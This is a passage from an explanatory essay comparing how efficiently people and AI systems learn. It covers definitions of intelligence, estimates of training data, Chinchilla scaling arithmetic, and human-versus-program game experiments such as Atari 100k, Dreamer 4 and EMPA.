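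Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people expect the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 to continue with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence. In Chollet's measure, a task has high difficulty when the simplest rule that fits past examples isn't good enough for new ones.

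Learning speed affects an agent's universal intelligence only through the reward it earns. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round. Another agent explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds, their totals are about 90 and 36, but the slower agent overtakes the faster one after round 640. Which agent is better depends on how much early reward matters.

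Limiting the total reward to 1 lets the penalty for slow learning vary between environments. A slow learner misses most of the reward if the amount available shrinks every round, but loses nothing if the environment gives the full reward whenever the agent first finds the right action. Legg and Hutter can therefore say that their measure tests how quickly an agent learns from data, though it does so more in some environments than in others.

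Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for what the agent knew beforehand. They accept that an agent with an impossibly large table of ready-made answers would count as highly intelligent, because it would succeed in a huge range of environments. On Chollet's measure, the same agent would score about zero, because it has the solutions before training.

Chollet also rejects a single scale of intelligence for every possible mind. Like Goldfeder and colleagues, he considers human intelligence specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple computer rule at finding the longest route. He would therefore judge human-like AI on tasks that matter to people.

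### Problems with program length

Nobody can calculate either measure exactly. Any program that solves a task gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest one, but no general method can prove that a shorter one doesn't exist. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that no computable estimate can even stay within a fixed margin of the shortest program's length for all strings.

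The result also depends on the programming language. In Gurevich's example, the generalisation-difficulty fraction is 1 bit over 100 bits, which gives a difficulty of 0.01. In another language, every length might be a million bits greater, and the same task would have a difficulty of 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1.

This is a serious problem for absolute scores, but it matters less for some comparisons. If every length in the card-game example grows by a million bits, the scores for A and B rise from 1.5 and 0.5 to about 2,500 and 830. A still scores three times as high, because *P* and *E* depend on differences between lengths, in which the extra million bits cancel out. But a real change of language wouldn't alter every length equally, so it could also change the ranking. Legg and Hutter acknowledge the same weakness in their own measure, though they expect it to be minor for highly capable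 agents if the language is simple.

Researchers can instead use a computable measure of complexity. Legg and Hutter describe the C-Test, which consists of letter puzzles ranked by a version of complexity that also counts a program's running time. The series a, d, g, j (next letter m) has a complexity of 9, and the harder series a, a, z, c, y, e, x (next letter g) has a complexity of 12. Complexity is practical to calculate for short strings of letters, but much harder for all the skills involved in using a programming language or everything a child knows about objects.

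Gurevich concludes that the mathematics is useful mainly as inspiration, and notes that Chollet proves no theorems with it. He still likes the informal idea that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that intelligence is nothing more than that. Chollet presents the formula as a guide for research and says other definitions may be equally valid.

### Priors that nobody can read off

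Even with an agreed way to estimate program length, researchers would still have to work out how much of a task's solution a learner had at the start. For a person, that includes both what is inborn and what they have learned from experience. A trained model's knowledge is spread over billions of weights, and researchers have no general way to extract the part relevant to a new task.

The measure also depends on when a model's learning is taken to begin. Pretraining counts as priors if the system under test is the trained model, but as experience if it is the untrained network and its training algorithm. Suppose program A is a language model whose priors of 0.3 came from pretraining. If it absorbed that information slowly, the same pretraining might count as 5.0 of experience. With the difficulty still at 0.6 and no other priors, A's figure would fall from 1.5 to 0.6/5.1, or about 0.12, even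 though the model and its behaviour are the same.

Chollet wants to control for knowledge about the world but not for inborn learning strategies, which he regards as part of intelligence. He concedes that the distinction is partly subjective, and that the human ability to navigate in two dimensions could count as either. His formula for priors doesn't make the distinction, since IS₀ includes the learner's methods as well as its knowledge.

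*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) criticises definitions based on learning efficiency for assuming too much about priors and computing resources. It adds that efficiency varies with the subject and the stage of learning. Fixing a skill threshold makes it possible to compare learners, but a different threshold can reverse the result. One learner might become a competent chess player faster than another but take longer to become a master.

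### Choosing the tasks and leaving out computing power

The choice of tasks and their values can also change which system ranks higher. Suppose one system scores 1.5 on visual puzzles and 0.2 on learning languages, while another scores 0.5 and 0.8. If both tasks have a value of 1, the systems average 0.85 and 0.65, so the first ranks higher. If the value of learning languages is raised to 3, the averages become 1.05 and 1.45, and the second ranks higher.

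Chollet accepts that these values are subjective and sees no neutral alternative. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on energy use, reaches a similar position. It starts with Legg and Hutter's formula, which it calls practically uncomputable, and replaces the infinite set of environments with a finite list of tasks, so someone has to choose the tasks and their weights.

The basic formula also does not account for computing power. A program that tries ten billion possible rules before finding the right one can get the same score as a child who sees it at once, if both start with the same relevant knowledge and receive the same information. Chollet left computing power out because he thought efficient use of information was a more useful target for research. He suggested that others could add terms for computation, time, energy or the risks of gathering experience.

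Legg and Hutter argue against including computing resources in a definition of intelligence. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. The example is persuasive if the question is what the rat can do, but less helpful to someone who wants to know how much further a method could go with the same hardware.

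A measure also needs some connection to abilities outside the test. When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about Chollet's definition, Valiant wanted to know what real-world phenomenon it corresponded to. IQ tests partly meet this requirement, because their scores help predict school results. Chollet proposed studying whether scores on his own benchmark were similarly predictive, but had not done so when he published it.

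### Making priors equal by design

Chollet agrees that measuring a system's prior knowledge (*P*) in full would be impractical. To avoid having to calculate it, he proposes comparing only systems with roughly equal priors, on the same tasks and up to the same skill threshold. The more intelligent system is then the one that needs less experience to reach that threshold.

To compare people with machines, he bases the shared priors on core knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about the basic notions that people are born with or acquire very early. It has four parts:

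- Objects hold together, continue to exist when out of sight, and affect each other only by contact.
- Some objects are agents, which have goals and pursue them efficiently.
- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, and an inside and outside.

A test built on this list can use shapes and counting, but not words, arrows, pictures of cats or games such as chess. Chollet's ARC puzzles are built this way. The tasks must also be new to both the system and its developers, or a developer could solve them and build the answers into the system.

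The approach assumes that its list of inborn priors is right. Chollet says the exact set is still an open question, and the psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler, whom Gurevich quotes, suggest a possible fifth item concerning social partners.

It also assumes that people get little help from anything beyond the list. An adult has spent decades looking at diagrams, tiled floors and board games. That experience may make a puzzle easier even when solving it requires only core knowledge.

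The same concern applies to machines. Chollet says that researchers shouldn't use such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. A language model trained on a large part of the internet may well have such priors, but checking would require measuring them, which the test was designed to avoid. The comparison is easier to defend for a small system whose developers know exactly what they built in and what data they used.

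Even with equal priors, a benchmark score is not the full measure. Chollet had no figures for the generalisation difficulty of his puzzles, and the score is the number a system solves from a fixed set of examples. He suggested a format closer to the formula, in which the test-taker could keep requesting new examples of a task and receiving feedback until its answers were reliably correct. Its score would be the amount of feedback it needed.

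## Counts of the data that people and machines use

Chollet's measure requires a figure for experience. In most arguments about human and machine learning, people get this figure by counting words, games or hours, then divide the machine's total by the person's. The resulting ratios range from less than one to more than ten million, mostly because people disagree about what to count. The counts are also limited because they record the data a learner used, which may be far more than it needed to reach the same skill.

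### Words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to roughly 200 million words over 18 years of 16-hour days. He estimates that leading language models are pretrained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and calls the difference close to a million-fold.

A ratio of a million requires 200 trillion tokens. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, the LessWrong reply to Bouchard, gives lower figures for open models: 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 40 trillion for its Llama 4 Scout.

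| Words the person has met | Tokens the model trained on | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million (age 18) | 15 trillion | 75,000 |
| 200 million (age 18) | 40 trillion | 200,000 |
| 200 million (age 18) | 200 trillion | 1,000,000 |
| 100 million (age 12) | 40 trillion | 400,000 |

The figure of 100 million words by age 12 comes from the LessWrong post, which describes the gap as roughly four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000, though its numbers give a factor of more than 100,000. A word is often more than one token, so an exact conversion from words to tokens would lower every ratio in the table by perhaps a quarter.

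A bigger problem is that the two learners don't end up with the same skills. A large language model can write in many languages and answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry, which few 18-year-olds can do. Some of its trillions of tokens went into that breadth, and the ratio doesn't show how many. Patel points out that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and are no less intelligent, so the human total is also more than a person needs.

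### Years of StarCraft II

Bouchard divides AlphaStar's 60,000 years of self-play by 23 years of human practice to get a ratio of about 2,600. The 23 years are a deliberate overestimate, equal to 16 hours a day from birth to age 35. The 60,000 years are harder to trace, because the figure appears neither in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the paper by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues on the finished system, nor in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced an earlier version.

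The paper does contain enough to work out a total, as the LessWrong post does. DeepMind trained 12 agents for 44 days in a "league", where they played each other and saved copies of earlier agents. For each agent, the training program processed about 50,000 steps per second. It used each stretch of recorded play twice, so about 25,000 of those steps were new. A step covered about 0.369 seconds of game time on average. The total is therefore

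12 × 25,000 × 0.369 × 44 × 86,400 ≈ 4.2 × 10^11 seconds,

or about 13,300 years. That is 580 times Bouchard's 23 years. Even if every one of the 50,000 steps had been new, the total would be about 26,700 years, less than half of 60,000.

The 13,300 years are the total for the whole league, and each agent played only about 1,100 of them. The smaller number is a fairer comparison in one respect, because a professional's hours don't include the years their opponents spent practising. In the version DeepMind announced in January 2019, each agent had up to 200 years of play before one of them faced MaNa, the professional in Bouchard's example. AlphaStar won that match 5–0, but it had to master only one of the game's three factions on one map, and it could see all visible units without moving the camera.

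The choice of figure for humans matters just as much. The last column of this table is based on a professional who has played for 10,000 hours, which is a little over a year of nonstop play.

| Machine's experience | Years | Ratio to 23 years | Ratio to 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchard's figure | 60,000 | 2,600 | 53,000 |
| Whole league | 13,300 | 580 | 12,000 |
| One agent in the league | 1,100 | 48 | 970 |
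| One agent, January 2019 | up to 200 | 9 | 175 |

The errors in Bouchard's two figures have opposite effects on her ratio, so it isn't far from what more careful assumptions would give. AlphaStar did need far more play than a person does.

Most of AlphaStar's play went into the last stretch of its improvement. It began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games of about ten minutes each, or about 18.5 years of play. Vinyals and colleagues report that this stage alone put it above 84% of ranked players. The self-play that followed took it above 99.8%.

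### Hours of driving

Patel writes that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting the teenager's 16 previous years of physical experience, he finds that self-driving cars have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

According to the LessWrong post, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles autonomously, and Tesla's software has driven about 10 billion under customers' supervision. At an average of 30 miles an hour, these distances represent roughly 6.7 million and 330 million hours of driving. A person who is awake 16 hours a day has been awake for about 93,000 hours by age 16.

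| | Ratio to 20 hours of practice | Ratio to 16 years of waking life |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 330,000 | 70 |
| Tesla | 17 million | 3,600 |

Patel's range fits Tesla's mileage but not Waymo's, and mileage is a poor measure of training data for both companies. The cars could already drive when they covered these miles, and a network learns nothing from much of a routine commute. The totals also leave out the billions of simulated miles on which Waymo trains its software.

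The LessWrong post attributes much of the gap to the size of the computer in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at four bits each. The human brain has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If one synapse is roughly equivalent to one weight, the teenager's network is more than 4,000 times larger than the car's. Smaller networks generally need more data to reach the same level of performance.

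Byrnes rejects this explanation in the comments but does not give his reasons. One objection to it is that a data centre has enough memory to train a much larger network than a car could carry. If size were the main problem, such a network should be able to learn to drive from far less data. Neither side cites a test of this.

### What a child sees

A count of words leaves out everything a child learns by looking, touching and moving. LeCun estimated in 2024 that by the age of four, a child's eyes have delivered about 57 times as much data as the text used to train a large language model. The LessWrong post revises his figures. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest that a fibre of the optic nerve carries about 10 bits per second, where LeCun assumed 80. Each eye has about a million fibres, and the post counts the second eye as adding only 20%, because both eyes see much the same scene. A child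 is awake for about 200 million seconds by the age of 12, so the total is

1,000,000 × 10 × 1.2 × 200,000,000 = 2.4 × 10^15 bits,

or 300 terabytes. Forty trillion tokens of text contain about 1.6 × 10^14 bits, at four bits of information per token. On this count, the child has received 15 times as much data as the model. If each token counts for the 16 bits it takes up in storage, the factor falls to about 4.

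Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, counting all the senses. The post's figure for vision alone, converted at four bits per token, is 600 trillion tokens. The estimates differ by a factor of about a thousand or more because there is no agreed way to convert seeing into tokens. Consecutive moments of vision are also nearly identical, and the post doesn't subtract that repetition.

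Patel and Byrnes both reply that people born blind are just as intelligent as anyone else. Byrnes believes that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, yet even deafblind people are about as competent as others, except where the missing senses are directly relevant. He adds that a fair count would include the images used to train AI models.

The example of blind children is a good answer to the idea that people are intelligent because they take in so much visual data. It is weaker support for going back to the ratio based on words. Even if a blind child receives only 1% of the sensory data, that is still about 6 trillion tokens at the post's conversion rate, and a model trained on 40 trillion tokens has received only about seven times as much. A better reading is that most of the bits were redundant, which would make raw bits the wrong unit for comparing people with machines.

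### What evolution could have supplied

Another objection is that evolution was our pretraining, so it is unfair to count only what a person learns in one lifetime. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the results of such training. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, while a leading model takes up terabytes. The genome actually holds only about 0.75 gigabytes, because each of its roughly 3 billion base pairs has four possible values and so carries two bits. That is one bit for every 25,000 of the brain's 150 trillion synapses, so people can't be born with a stored list of trained connection strengths.

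People could still be born with something compact and valuable. In the number game, a short list of sensible rules let people learn from four examples. Patel suggests that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, which are the standards the brain uses to judge its own errors.

Atari games provide some evidence that a simple inborn drive can help a great deal. Rewards in Montezuma's Revenge are so rare that many programs never found enough to learn from. The LessWrong post describes programs that receive an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, a crude form of curiosity. One of them, Agent57, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari test. According to the post, Byrnes doubts that inborn rewards explain much of the overall gap.

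Patel's second reply, which doesn't depend on the size of the genome, is that even if evolution gives people the equivalent of everything a model gets from pretraining, this doesn't explain why a trained model still needs so much data for each further skill.

### How much data a larger model would save

Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain is larger than current models. Patel compares 100 trillion synapses with about 5 trillion weights in a leading model, a factor of 20. The LessWrong post compares 150 trillion synapses with a rumoured 10 trillion weights in Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a factor of 15. Patel's argument that size alone can't close the gap rests on the Chinchilla formula, from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

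*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

*N* is again the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens. Call *A*/*N*^*a* the size term and *B*/*D*^*b* the data term. The computing power needed for training is proportional to *N* × *D*. On a fixed budget, a model with 1% more weights must therefore train on about 1% less data. That lowers the size term by about *a*% and raises the data term by about *b*%. At the best possible split, the two changes cancel out:

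*a* · *A*/*N*^*a* = *b* · *B*/*D*^*b*

The size term is therefore *b*/*a* times the data term, and together they are (1 + *b*/*a*) times the data term.

If the model grows without limit, the data term can take up the old total of both, so the smaller amount of data, *D*′, satisfies

*B*/*D*′^*b* = (1 + *b*/*a*) · *B*/*D*^*b*

which gives

*D*/*D*′ = (1 + *b*/*a*)^(1/*b*)

With the published values, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28, this is the factor of 8.5 that Patel rounded up.

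Those values were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered about 240 of the original training runs from the positions and colours of points in a graph in the original paper. The published formula fitted these runs badly, partly because the paper had rounded *b* from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The original team's fitting program had also stopped too early, as the team later confirmed. The corrected formula gives an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per weight, which DeepMind used for its Chinchilla model, whereas the original fit gave about 70.

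Other researchers have fitted the formula to different data or changed its form. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) used a different collection of web text and set the two exponents equal. In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues found that extra data helps a large model more than the formula allows, and they raised the sum of the size and data terms to a power, *k*. This power cancels out at both steps of the derivation, so the expression for the maximum saving stays the same.

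| Source of the exponents | *a* | *b* | Maximum saving in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla paper, rounded | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 |
| Chinchilla paper, unrounded | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 |
| Videau and colleagues, public set of runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 |
| Videau and colleagues, their own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 |

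Patel is right that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. If one synapse is equivalent to one weight, as he assumes, a model would have to be 15 to 20 times larger to match the brain. Under the corrected constants, that increase would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about 4. A synapse may be equivalent to more than one weight, but even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about 7.

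The saving in data can be larger if the starting point isn't the best split between model size and data. Companies have good reason to train small models on a lot of data, because small models are cheaper to run. For a language model with 32 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives a size term 3.4 times the data term, so an infinitely large model could match it with 57 times less data. This supports the LessWrong post's point about small networks in cars. However, the larger model would still need about 260 billion tokens, over a thousand times the number of words a person meets by age 18.

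### What the formula doesn't cover

The maximum saving is a rough guide, because a brain-sized network trained on one person's lifetime of words is far outside the range of the experiments used to fit the formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in computing power grows between the runs used to fit it and the runs it predicts. Videau and colleagues found the largest errors where model size and data were most out of balance, as they would be for this network.

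The formula also measures error in predicting the next token, a task people are bad at. Under the corrected constants, a brain-sized model with 150 trillion weights trained on 200 million tokens would have an error of about 3.7, which means that it would typically give the correct next token a probability of about 2%. A model with 5 trillion weights trained on 100 trillion tokens would give it about 16%. The LessWrong post notes that language models from 2022 were already better than people at this task. A person can speak fluently after 200 million words without predicting the next token well, so the data needed for equal error may differ greatly from the data needed for equal competence.

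The formula was also designed for one way of training a network. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applied it to diffusion language models, which fill in words throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. The exponents were similar, so this change alone would not raise the limit by much. The brain differs from a language model in many more ways. Byrnes mentions that it keeps learning throughout life and plans ahead using a model of the world. He grants that the brain could in principle be an enormous language model, and that this would explain its efficiency, but he doesn't think it is one.

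Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. If so, making today's models larger won't close the gap, but the formula can't predict how hard it would be to find a better method. It also doesn't cover anything a model learns after pretraining.

### Training on limited data

Some researchers fix the amount of data and look for ways to learn more from it. In the BabyLM Challenge, a research competition, entrants train language models on roughly as much language as a child hears, which the organisers round to 100 million words by age 13. The LessWrong post reports that entries that put easy text first improved little. This result counts against one popular explanation of how children learn so quickly, which is that adults give them easy material first.

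A second approach creates extra text from the original collection. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a method from 2025, developers find pairs of documents on related subjects, train a model to write the second document of each pair when given the first, and then run it over the whole collection to produce new documents. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so it doesn't use the connections between documents that express the same idea in different ways. In tests on models with 3 and 6 billion weights and up to a trillion tokens, the method achieved up to about 60% of the improvement from 20 times as much original text.

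Training can begin without any language. The same post describes work by Lee and colleagues (2026), who first trained a model on patterns from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Each sequence followed a different random rule, so the model could predict the next step only by working out the rule from the earlier steps. They used a file-compression program to discard patterns that were too simple or too chaotic.

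After training on 160 million tokens of these patterns, the model learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model trained from scratch. Its final perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, was up to 6% lower. Starting instead with ten times as much web text, 1.6 billion tokens, helped less. This suggests that part of what a model gains from pretraining is a general tendency to look for rules, which it can acquire without any human data.

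All of these gains are far smaller than the gap. If the benefit of extra text grows with the logarithm of the amount, 60% of the improvement from 20 times as much text is equivalent to having about 6 times as much text. Repeating the text four times is equivalent to having up to 4 times as much, the cellular automata perhaps 1.6 times, and unlimited model size about 7 times. Even if these gains multiply, which nobody has shown, together they come to a factor of roughly 270, while the smallest ratio for language was 75,000.

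Progress has been greater in games. The LessWrong post describes EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program that learns to predict how an Atari game will respond, plans with those predictions, and repeatedly re-examines its past play. After the equivalent of two hours of play per game, it beat the human score in 15 of 26 games. DQN's results had required 924 hours per game. People still beat every program in the comparison at nine of the games, including Frostbite.

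Such programs use more computing power to make up for having less data. Byrnes objects to leaving the extra practice out of the count. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and similar games, which trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had played the rest "in its head", he would still consider the 40 million important for understanding how it learns. A person replaying a memory is also not attending to anything new, so mental rehearsal replaces some experience instead of adding to it. For a company with little data but plenty of computing power, the relevant count would be the 100 real games.

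### Data for added skills

The same question applies to any count of the data used to teach a trained model a new skill. When AI companies teach a model office work or programming, much of the training is reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce attempts like its successful ones.

This works only if some attempts succeed. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing a task can learn from its occasional successes, but one with a 1 in a billion chance will almost certainly learn nothing. Patel says this is why companies need so many worked solutions from human experts, which raise the chance of success enough for the model to learn from practice.

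Suppose a student learns a procedure from 50 exercises and tries each one twice, while a model gets 5,000 exercises and tries each one 1,000 times. The model gets 100 times as many exercises but makes 50,000 times as many attempts. The first ratio matters more to a company that pays experts to write the exercises, but the second is a better measure of how efficiently the model learns from practice.

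Patel sees the market for AI models as further evidence that data is important. He cites the research organisation Epoch AI, which found that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. He thinks competitors can catch up so quickly because they can train on a leading model's answers, even though they can't copy its developers' private training methods. This is plausible, but competitors could also be discovering similar methods themselves.

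His robotics example is more direct. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for AI systems to do complex, open-ended work with robot arms. The comparison isn't quite even, because the person already knows how to handle objects and only has to learn the controls.

Patel's case would be stronger if it included a direct measurement of how much data a person and a trained model with similar background knowledge each need to learn the same new skill to the same standard. The amount of data companies buy is only an upper limit on what their models need, because a company that can afford more examples has little reason to test whether fewer would be enough.

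## Experiments that give people and machines the same task

The most direct way to compare two learners is to give them the same unfamiliar task and record how quickly each improves. Researchers have mostly used video games for this. A game keeps score automatically, and its designers can change what players see without changing the rules.

### A platform game without the familiar clues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game with platforms, ladders, spikes, a pink enemy, a key and a door. Players had to take the key to the door, but the researchers told them only to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible. The researchers then made versions that hid or changed the clues people normally rely on. They recruited 120 people online for each version, and nobody played twice.

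| What the researchers changed | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Climbing a ladder takes an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background textures hide where players can stand or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for the enemy | 6.1 | 13.7 |
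| Textures as above, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the real objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual clues disappear at once | 20 | 40 |

The decoys hurt people's performance more than any other single change. People seem to rely less on knowing that keys open doors than on the more basic assumption that anything that stands out is worth visiting. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants have a primitive notion of objects by two months, long before they can quickly recognise particular ones.

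In the hardest version, players wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average includes only people who finished, so it probably understates the difficulty.

Even these players could still use a lot of what they knew. They knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. They could find their way around a screen and expected the game to have a goal. In separate versions that rotated the screen by 90 degrees or reversed the controls, the average time rose to about 3 minutes.

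The game was too big for the reinforcement-learning programs of the time, so the machine played a smaller one with the same kinds of objects. Forty people finished this smaller game in just under a minute, using about 3,000 actions. Forty others needed about 6,500 actions after the researchers redrew it without familiar pictures. A curiosity-driven program needed about 4 million actions for either version. Redrawing the game therefore reduced people's advantage, from the program needing about 1,300 times as many actions as they did to about 600 times as many.

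Hiding what the objects were, where they were or what they could be used for made no significant difference to the program's performance, but it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. Its network detects the same visual patterns everywhere on the screen, which amounts to a built-in assumption that things that look alike are alike. The figures are averages of five successful runs and exclude any failures.

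At the pace people played the smaller game, they would take roughly 60,000 actions in 20 minutes. That is still far fewer than 4 million, even though the game is harder. The visual clues account for an 11-fold difference in people's speed, but the experiment can't show whether the rest of their advantage comes from knowledge they still had or from a better way of learning.

Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward because it found prizes hidden elsewhere.

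### Two hours of Atari

The Atari 100k benchmark gives a program 100,000 actions in each of 26 Atari games. Each action lasts four frames, so this comes to about 1.85 hours of play. To compare different games, researchers convert each result to a human-normalised score:

(program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play scores 0 and the human standard scores 1. According to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), the human scores come from professional players in DeepMind's work on DQN.

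*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) got strong results by learning a model of each game and using it to plan. One part of its network turns the screen into a compact description of the current situation. A second predicts the next situation and any reward after a given action. A third suggests promising actions, and a fourth estimates how much reward a situation will eventually bring.

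To choose a move, the program samples several actions and predicts what would follow each. It repeatedly drops the weaker candidates and uses more of its simulated steps on the rest. The network then trains on the result of this search, so it suggests better actions next time. The program also uses its improved model to re-estimate how good the situations in earlier play were.

Wang and colleagues report a mean human-normalised score of 2.428 and a median of 1.286. The game-by-game scores in the same paper give a mean of 2.68 and a median of 1.23, so the published averages may come from a slightly different set of runs. All four figures are above the human standard, but the program did far worse than people at some games.

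| Game | Human | EfficientZero V2 | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 1,971 | 22,774 | 12.4 |
| Qbert | 13,455 | 16,058 | 1.2 |
| Alien | 7,128 | 1,558 | 0.19 |
| Amidar | 1,720 | 185 | 0.10 |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

Breakout and Demon Attack account for 38% of the summed scores used to calculate the mean. In the 11 games where people did better, the program averaged only 0.20. The median doesn't reflect these failures either, since it would be the same if the program had scored zero in all 11.

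In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and earns nothing until it reaches the other side. EfficientZero V2 scored zero, while CURL, a much weaker program overall, scored 26.7. This suggests that EfficientZero V2 probably failed because it never came across its first reward.

Researchers still use Atari 100k in 2026. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) avoids the problem with the mean by averaging only the middle half of the scores. On that measure, BBF, a 2023 program that does not plan inside a model of the game, scored 0.84. Five BBF networks that pooled their estimates scored 0.96 but used about eight times as much computing. EfficientZero V2 scores about 1.26 when its game averages are trimmed in the same way, so it probably remains ahead of both.

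High scores on this benchmark are also weak evidence that a system can play games that require patient exploration. Feigenbaum and colleagues note that its 26 games don't need advanced exploration or memory.

Current general-purpose models can play Atari games without training on the particular game. *AtariBench* (2026) tested nine of them on 20 games, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks. Each run lasted only 30 seconds, so the results mostly reflect what a model had learned before the run.

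### Learning Minecraft from recordings

EfficientZero V2 still has to play the real game in order to learn. Dreamer 4, the Minecraft system that learned to collect diamonds inside its own simulation, trained entirely on recordings. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it in three stages:

1. It learned to predict the next frames of video from the earlier frames and the player's actions, using 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors.
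2. It learned to imitate the contractors on 20 tasks and to predict when a task would earn a reward, using labels in the recordings.
3. Starting from recorded moments, it continued the game inside its own predictions. Training favoured choices that turned out better than expected and discouraged large departures from the contractors' style of play.

Hafner and colleagues then ran 1,000 hour-long tests in the real game. Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, but found a diamond in only 0.7%. In this case, a detailed model of one game was more useful than broad knowledge. The researchers trained Gemma 3, a vision-language model that had already learned from far more data, to imitate the same recordings, and it made an iron pickaxe in 11% of tests.

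Experienced players find a diamond in about 20 minutes. That figure measures how well they play after learning, so comparing it with the 2,541 hours would exaggerate the difference in learning speed. A fair comparison would use the total time beginners practiced to reach a given success rate.

An earlier version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), learned by playing Minecraft, without recordings of people playing. Every copy the researchers trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, or roughly 1,400 hours at the game's usual 20 steps a second.

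### A program with human-like assumptions

If people learn games quickly because of what they already assume, a program with similar assumptions should also learn quickly. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues tested this in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) with a program called EMPA. Its designers built in the assumptions that games contain different kinds of objects, objects of the same kind behave alike, some objects chase or avoid others, and objects affect each other only when they touch.

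EMPA represents its guess about a game as a short program listing the objects, what happens when they collide, and how a player wins or loses. A game with ten kinds of object has more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible descriptions. EMPA uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to those that best explain what has happened so far, much as in the number game. To learn more, it brings together kinds of objects whose collisions it has no data on yet. It plans by simulating the game with its best current description, and it breaks a distant goal into smaller ones, such as getting a key before going to a locked door.

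The researchers recruited 300 people, each of whom played six of 90 games, so 20 people played each game. They knew only that they could use the arrow keys and the space bar. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, with the colours assigned at random, so its appearance gave nothing away. Each game had four to six levels, and the researchers calculated learning efficiency as

(levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken).

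A player who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 0.005. A player who wins two of the five in 100,000 steps scores 0.000008, 1/625 as much.

EMPA's efficiency was between a tenth and ten times that of people on 79 of the 90 games, and it was more efficient than people on roughly two-thirds. Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game about pushing boxes into holes, EMPA and the typical person solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN took 250,000 steps to solve two levels and did not solve the other three within a million steps.

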